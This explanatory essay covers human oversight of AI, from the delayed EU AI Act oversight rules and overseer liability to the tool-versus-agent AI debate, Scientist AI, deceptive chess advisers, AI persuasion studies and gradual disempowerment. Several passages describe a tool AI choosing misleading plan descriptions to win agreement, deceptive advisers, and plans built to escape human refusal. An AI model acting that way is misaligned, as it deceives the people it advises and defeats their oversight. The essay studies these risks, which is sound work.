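Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU did this because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The amended *Article 113* contains the new dates.

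| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 on solely automated decisions | Already applies |
| AI Act bans on practices such as social scoring | Since 2 February 2025, with further bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Supporting AI literacy among staff | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14 for credit scoring, hiring, biometric identification and other listed uses | From 2 December 2027 |
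| Article 14 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The employer's duty to choose competent overseers has moved to the same later dates. Until then, the closest duty in the Act is the one on AI literacy. Employers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

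Article 14's oversight requirements may not apply to some systems even after 2027. Under the amending regulation (EUR-Lex), a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could run it for years without meeting those requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

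Someone in OQ's position today would therefore have to rely on the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling. Those could change too, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. As of August 2026, the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes.

### Who takes the blame

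Laws that require a human overseer also make it easy to find someone to blame. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at high altitude and at night. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected the data. It sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The aircraft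 hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The pilots made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. Elish argues that this leaves out how automation had changed their job. They had lost most of their practice in flying by hand, and the automation returned control to them when the aircraft was hardest to fly. People who ask only who was at the controls will hold the pilots responsible and learn little about how to prevent the next crash.

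The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly worries that Article 14 could make the overseer a "liability sponge" who takes on liability that would otherwise fall on the companies. The AI Act places its duties on providers and on the organisations that use their systems, not on individual overseers. But other laws can still apply to the overseer, as they did to the employee in Uber's test car, and an employer can dismiss someone without going to court. After an accident, a company could use the list in Article 14 to argue that its overseer understood the system, knew about automation bias and had a stop button, and was therefore at fault. An officer who approved the Minab strike could be blamed in the same way.

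However, people have little reason to check when nobody in particular is responsible, and someone who expects to answer for a bad payment is more likely to phone the supplier. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a bonus combined with immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected, and they also rejected fewer correct answers. This suggests that some automation bias comes from a lack of effort, and that people make the effort when they have something to gain, though a threat of blame may not work as well as a reward.

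The reply holds only if checking can make a difference. Let *p* be the probability that a suggestion is harmful, *L* the personal cost to the overseer of letting a harmful one through, and *k* the cost of checking in time and effort. If checking raises the catch rate from *c*₀ to *c*₁, an overseer who thinks only of their own interests will check when

*p*(*c*₁ − *c*₀)*L* > *k*

Suppose one suggestion in 100 is harmful, missing a harmful one costs the overseer €2,000, and each check takes effort worth €5. If checking raises the share of harmful suggestions caught from 10% to 60%, it saves the overseer €10 on average, so it is worth the effort. But if the overseer can only check a file that repeats the machine's conclusion, the catch rate might rise only from 10% to 11%. Checking then saves 20 cents on average, and the penalty for a miss would have to exceed €50,000 to make it worthwhile.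 Even then, checking would catch only one more of every 100 harmful suggestions.

A heavy penalty can also lead an overseer to refuse everything that looks unusual, or to follow the AI because agreeing with it is easier to defend, as some physicians may do for fear of a malpractice suit. The employer or the developer is usually better placed to raise *c*₁, by giving reviewers independent information and enough time. It therefore makes sense to hold the company liable for those conditions and the overseer for carelessness within them, which gives the overseer a reason to check without excusing the company.

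Deciding who was careless is harder in some arrangements than in others. Chiodo and colleagues, who ranked arrangements by how much a person can influence the machine, argue that making a decision easier to explain unavoidably makes it harder to assign responsibility. When a driver can only accept or reject a finished route from a planning program, it is clear who accepted the route but hard to say why the program chose it. When the program asks the driver a series of questions along the way, the route is much easier to explain, but it is harder to say whose fault a bad route was because both the driver and the program contributed to it.

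The trade-off is real, though "unavoidable" may be too strong. If the planner keeps a record of the exchange, an investigator can sometimes find the answer that led to the failure by changing one answer at a time and running the program again. This will not single out one answer when the failure needed three together, two from the driver and one from the program. A system that learns or responds randomly also may not give the same result twice.

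The simple arrangement also looks better in this comparison than it should, because it makes responsibility easy to assign, but not necessarily to the right person. Anyone could blame Ines within seconds, even though her manager told her to approve whatever the system proposed.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them ask people to judge an algorithm's advice reliably and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do.

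If he is right, the rules not only fail to restrain flawed systems but can also give them legitimacy. Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that often wrongly flags people for fraud. Using the software without human review might be impossible to defend, but once the office promises that a caseworker will make every final decision, critics have less to object to and the office can go ahead. The caseworkers then follow the software, and when someone innocent loses their benefits, the office can blame the caseworker.

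Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and present evidence that its proposed human oversight works in practice. The public and its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved.

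Much of the evidence published since then supports his doubts about overseers. Testers stopped 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands, and physicians working with a failing heart-sound AI did little better than chance. But people who approved an assistant's actions one at a time, with each described in plain language, stopped well over half of those that went too far. How well oversight works therefore seems to depend heavily on the conditions. This weakens the general claim that people can't oversee AI, but it also gives more reason to demand evidence in each case.

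Under his proposal, a legislature or public panel with forty algorithms to approve may come to treat them as Ines treats her payments. Evidence gathered before adoption also goes out of date when the developer updates the software or new staff take over, so an agency would have to repeat its tests. The proposal concerns government, and SCHUFA, Uber and Arizona's insurers are private, but a regulator could still ask such companies for the same evidence before accepting their claim that a human decides.

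If an agency can't show that its overseers catch errors, it would have to defend the algorithm as if nobody were checking it. Some algorithms would pass, such as a program that sends reminders about library books, which doesn't need a caseworker to approve each one. The fraud software would fail, and the welfare office could no longer justify using it by having a person sign the accusations.

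## The proposal to build AI that only gives advice

If people are poor at stopping an AI's harmful actions, developers could build an AI that takes no actions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this design tool AI. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to build advanced AI with safe goals, and objected that it had neglected tool AI, which he considered safer.

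His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no goal that depends on where the driver goes, so it has nothing to gain by misleading the driver.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and some alternatives. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can therefore leave out the second. A tool that needed more data could display a request for it, with the reason. Karnofsky thought such a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

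A tool AI's advice takes effect only when a person acts on it, so the AI's safety depends partly on what that person is able and willing to refuse.

### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Suppose a tool displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. Nor can a person fully check a chess program's recommendation to move a pawn, because the program bases it on a search through billions of move sequences. After a dozen answers like these, the user is trusting the tool without being able to check its reasons.

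A designer might respond by requiring plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky uses a reader's example to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will die soon whatever they do, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction was easy to understand and correct.

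People can sometimes check a plan without understanding it, though. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells, then on animals, before any patient receives it. This works when a plan has a small first step that people can undo, so it would not help an officer whom an AI advises to launch a missile.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he had made little progress in trying to say exactly what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Catch rates now provide part of the answer for ordinary mistakes, but they are less informative about a system whose suggestions depend on how it predicts the overseer will react.

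### When the tool predicts its reader's reaction

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, thought that summarising plans for people was nearly the whole problem. An effective plan to improve the world would probably be a long list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and programs to run. The reader would have to rely on the tool's description of the plan's results. If designers score descriptions by whether people later agree that they were good, a harmful plan with an attractive description could score highest.

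Whether a tool has an incentive to mislead people depends on what it calculates. Suppose city officials ask a tool how to reduce traffic in the city centre, and it evaluates three possible outputs.

| What the tool could display | Traffic reduction if the city does it | Chance that the city agrees | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes, described accurately | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| A permanent ban on cars, described accurately | 40% | 20% | 8% |
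| The same ban, described as a one-week trial | 40% | 90% | 36% |

Ranking plans by what would happen if the city carried them out gives a tool no advantage for lying about the ban, since the description doesn't affect the 40%, but a tool that ranks its possible displays by expected reduction would pick the lie. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, noticed the same ambiguity about whether the program predicts what follows if people carry out an action or what follows if the program displays it.

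Karnofsky's description fits the harmless version better. But a company that improves its tool based on how many customers adopt the tool's plans is training it to win agreement, whatever its designers intended. Users already give above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude's judgement could replace their own.

Armstrong conceded that tools have one advantage. If a plan consisted of killing people one by one, an agent could just start, whereas people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious and stop. However, a tool that predicts this reaction would discard such plans as ineffective and keep the ones that people won't want to stop until it is too late. A tool that merely makes mistakes doesn't select plans this way, so every bad plan that people recognise and refuse is a clear gain.

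Having a human in the loop also limits the damage a tool can do because people act slowly, but this limit applies to each person separately. If ten million people ask the tool the same question one morning, they can all act on the same bad answer by noon.

The limit also disappears if the plan's first step is to run a program. Another commenter on the repost imagined a tool that prompts its user to press Enter to achieve peace. The user does, and two years later only crickets are left.

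### Whether competition favours agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that developers would have strong reasons to build agents even if tools were safe. An AI that acts on its own can do more and work faster than one that waits for a person. Branwen added that agents can become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run.

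As Yudkowsky had pointed out to Karnofsky, most software already acts without human approval. A car changes its fuel mix without input from the driver, and a high-frequency trading program places orders in microseconds. In such cases, the drawbacks of seeking human input outweigh the benefits.

Karnofsky had considered that people might race for power. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to win would probably also ignore theories of how to make agents safe, so the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching dangerous agents.

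Steven Byrnes argues in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that competition is a reason to favour tools. However safe a design is, somebody will be tempted to build something more powerful and less safe, so society will eventually have to forbid some systems. He proposes a rule that a highly capable AI may do nothing except display pixels on a screen. An outside auditor would have some chance of verifying this, whereas a limit on an agent's impact would be vague. A rogue employee would also find it harder to turn a tool into an agent than to remove the restraints from an agent. If the tool were too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one.

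Byrnes offered this argument with low confidence and assumed that somebody had already found a way to make the tool honest. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

The market has so far gone the way Branwen expected. Claude Code, for example, now rarely asks for permission by default. This doesn't refute Byrnes, since governments have not tried his rule, but the rule restricts only the machine, and users remain free to do whatever it suggests. Claude scripted people's courtships for weeks by displaying only text, which the rule would have allowed.

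### A causal test for agents

Byrnes's rule classifies systems by what they can do directly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent because it would set a different price if it knew its customers responded differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

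Their simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The mouse's best choice is to go right. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead and let the mouse learn this from repeated trials, it will start going left. It will also switch sides if they make the floor so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

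The experimenters can then find out what the mouse wants. If they make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, it will stop adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of experiment into an algorithm that identifies which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

Thermostats are a borderline case. If a heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and developers' software strengthens whatever earns a reward. The finished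 system may be fixed, but training would have produced a different one if the world had been different.

### Two advisers with the same advice

Suppose two sleep apps both advise users to keep a sleep diary and send it in every morning. The clinic app learned from a fixed collection of old case notes to predict what sleep clinics recommend, and the clinics recommended the diary in 70% of those notes. The subscription app learned from what happened after people followed its advice. Its developers tried out different texts and made the app more likely to give those that led more users to renew. Among users who followed the diary advice, 60% renewed, compared with 45% of those who gave up coffee on the app's advice.

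Now suppose people grow tired of diaries, and only 30% of those who keep one renew. The developers retrain both apps from scratch.

| | Clinic app | Subscription app |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | Old case notes | Renewals after people follow the advice |
| Advice before the change | Keep a diary | Keep a diary |
| Advice after the change | Keep a diary | Give up coffee |

The clinic app gives the same advice as before because the notes haven't changed, but the subscription app changes its advice because the diary no longer has the effect its training rewards. By the causal test, the subscription app together with its training is an agent that pursues renewals, even though a person performs every act. That person's obedience is part of the path from the text to the renewal, just as the ice is part of the path from the mouse's choice to the cheese.

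Suppose instead that everyone who uses the clinic app obeys it without thinking. These users are its proxies, and its advice may affect millions of people. But if the diary began to ruin people's sleep, retraining the app on the same notes would produce the same advice. The users' obedience does not make the app an agent, because the app does not adapt its advice to its large influence on them. That does not make it safe, because it would keep recommending the diary as their sleep got worse. If the developers noticed and chose better notes, the developers, not the app, would be adapting to the effects.

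Nobody could distinguish the two apps by reading a single reply. An investigator would need to know how the developers trained them, or retrain them under changed conditions. Retraining is easy in a simulation but much harder when the effects are on people's lives. Kenton and colleagues add that the result depends on which variables the investigator includes. Someone who left renewals out of the model might conclude that the subscription app was pursuing diaries for their own sake.

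### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Training a system only to make accurate predictions may still produce an agent if the predictions affect the outcomes used to score them. Imagine an app that predicts whether local shops will close. If it predicts that a bakery will close, customers stop ordering and the bakery has a 95% chance of closing. If it predicts that the bakery will survive, the chance of closing is 30%. A prediction of closure is therefore right 95% of the time, and a prediction of survival 70%. If developers score the app on what happens after customers read its predictions, scoring for accuracy alone favours predicting closure, which makes the bakery more likely to close.

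Kenton and colleagues analyse a related arrangement that is common in reinforcement learning. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" follows the critic's advice. The critic's only objective is accuracy, and the actor's is to choose whatever the critic rates highest, but together they pursue the reward. If an analyst treats the actor as mere machinery, the resulting diagram wrongly shows a system with no incentive to influence the world.

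An AI that only gives advice can form an agent together with a user who acts on it. For example, someone might keep asking an app which investment will earn the most and buy whatever it names. That user chose the goal, whereas the company chose the goal of the subscription app, and its users may not know what that goal is.

### Scientist AI

The most developed current version of Karnofsky's idea is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. In June of that year, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists. The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true.

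LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people teaches it to care about the consequences of its outputs, which can give it goals that nobody intended. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on the means to act, goal-directedness and intelligence. It proposes limiting the first two while increasing intelligence. A screen-only rule would limit only the means to act.

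Two features of the training are supposed to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is that the training data record who said something separately from whether it is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The data include the fact that the company said so on a certain date, but leave open whether the product is safe. The Predictor would similarly treat a text in which someone pleads for their life as evidence about the writer, and so have less reason to imitate the plea.

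The other feature is that the effects of the Predictor's answers never count for or against it during training. It learns from a fixed set of data, as the clinic app did. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions by checking which did better after release. The Predictor can still estimate what would happen if someone published a prediction about the bakery. Separate code, which people can inspect, then uses written rules to select what to publish.

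That code also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the risk of a specific harm. For example, if the chance of the harm is 1 in 10,000 when the system withholds an answer and 1 in 100 when it displays it, displaying the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 101. The system withholds the answer if the increase is above a set threshold.

The main result of 2026 is a mathematical argument for the safety of this design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that under certain assumptions

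probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible Predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. Training can multiply that share by at most *C*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require the Predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and random errors would almost never do that. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both claims are plausible, but most of the argument depends on them, and nobody can test them on a finished Scientist AI yet. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How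 to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper also specifies what the method of recording evidence must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

The proof covers only goals that might arise inside the Predictor, not honest mistakes, people who misuse accurate predictions, or agents built around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs it can't express in words, which inspectors might miss.

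The design partly answers Yudkowsky's problem with the protein. A doctor who can't make sense of a DNA sequence can understand an estimate that the treatment has a 3% chance of killing the patient. But the doctor has to trust the estimate, and someone has to have asked about the right harm.

According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' agents, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too risky. The original proposal was for an AI that would leave all action to people, but in this role it would check other AI systems. *AI Safety* recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, which would still matter if the Predictor were wrong.

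### Chess with a deceptive adviser

Chess offers an easy way to test how well people handle an adviser that plays far better than they do. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and colleagues, including Armstrong, proposes training one chess adviser to help the player win and another to give deceptively bad advice so that the player loses. Players would not know which kind they had.

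A strong chess program can score every suggestion afterwards, so researchers could count how many bad moves a player accepts and how many good ones they refuse. The test would also be demanding, because a deceptive adviser could recommend excellent moves for most of the game and then one losing move in a complicated position. By then, a player who had carefully checked the early advice would have good reason to trust the adviser.

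Even so, blind trust might be the best strategy. Suppose a player wins 20% of games alone, 90% with an honest adviser and 5% with a deceptive one. If four advisers in five are deceptive, a player who always obeys wins 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22% of games, more than the 20% they would win alone. Always obeying makes sense in chess because the worst result of bad advice is a lost game, but it would be a terrible policy if a deceptive adviser could cause a disaster.

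In 2023, members of the web forum LessWrong played a few informal games like this, with stronger human players as advisers, some of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. There were too few games to estimate how often people can spot the deception, and it may be easier to spot in a human adviser than in a superhuman program.

### How far words can move people

An AI that can only display text can still persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially relevant to tool AI because people acted on what they read by giving their own money.

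*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

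The two figures reflect different amounts of persuasion, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about it. Opinions on an economic policy may also be harder to shift covertly than a private decision that someone has asked for help with. Still, the result is somewhat reassuring to anyone who fears that a chatbot could quietly change a population's politics through occasional remarks.

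It is less reassuring about tool AI. Karnofsky hoped that people would be safe if the software showed its reasoning and left them to decide. In the open conversation, people could see that the chatbot was arguing for something and were free to reject it, yet many changed their minds. They may have been right to, since persuasive arguments can be good ones. But a tool trained to bring in donations or renewals will tend to produce whatever text does that, whether or not its arguments are good.

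### When every approved suggestion looks reasonable

People could also lose control through honest, helpful advice, without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human work and judgement, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied, and votes and consumer choices may lose much of their force. These changes can reinforce each other, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the government.

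Suppose a town council asks an AI how to save money. The AI suggests closing a small planning office whose work it can do more cheaply, and the council agrees after a careful debate. Later it suggests replacing the auditors, then the staff who compare suppliers. If each suggestion removes just 2% of the council's remaining ability to run the town without the AI, about 13% of the original ability (0.98¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 suggestions. The councillors never got to consider all these changes as a single proposal, which they might have rejected.

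The councillors would have refused a bad suggestion, so they are not proxies. But a high catch rate doesn't help them, because each suggestion was good on its own. The harm comes from the suggestions taken together, so someone would have to review them together.

One objection is that people have handed work to others for centuries without losing control of their societies. Few voters could run a power station or audit a bank, yet they can still replace a government that does these things badly. An honest adviser might even make it easier to keep control, because the council could ask what it will no longer be able to do in ten years if it continues like this, and hire planners if it dislikes the answer.

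Kulveit and colleagues' argument is still serious, because earlier specialists were people, with votes, wages and an interest in how the town was run. Replacing them with software removes that interest from the institution. Competition could also keep the council from giving up the AI, as Branwen's argument suggests, if neighbouring towns that rely on AI can offer lower taxes. But the 2% in the example is an assumption, and some suggestions may leave the council better able to manage by itself. The council could test how well it manages by running the planning office without the AI for a month each year, while it still employs people who remember how.
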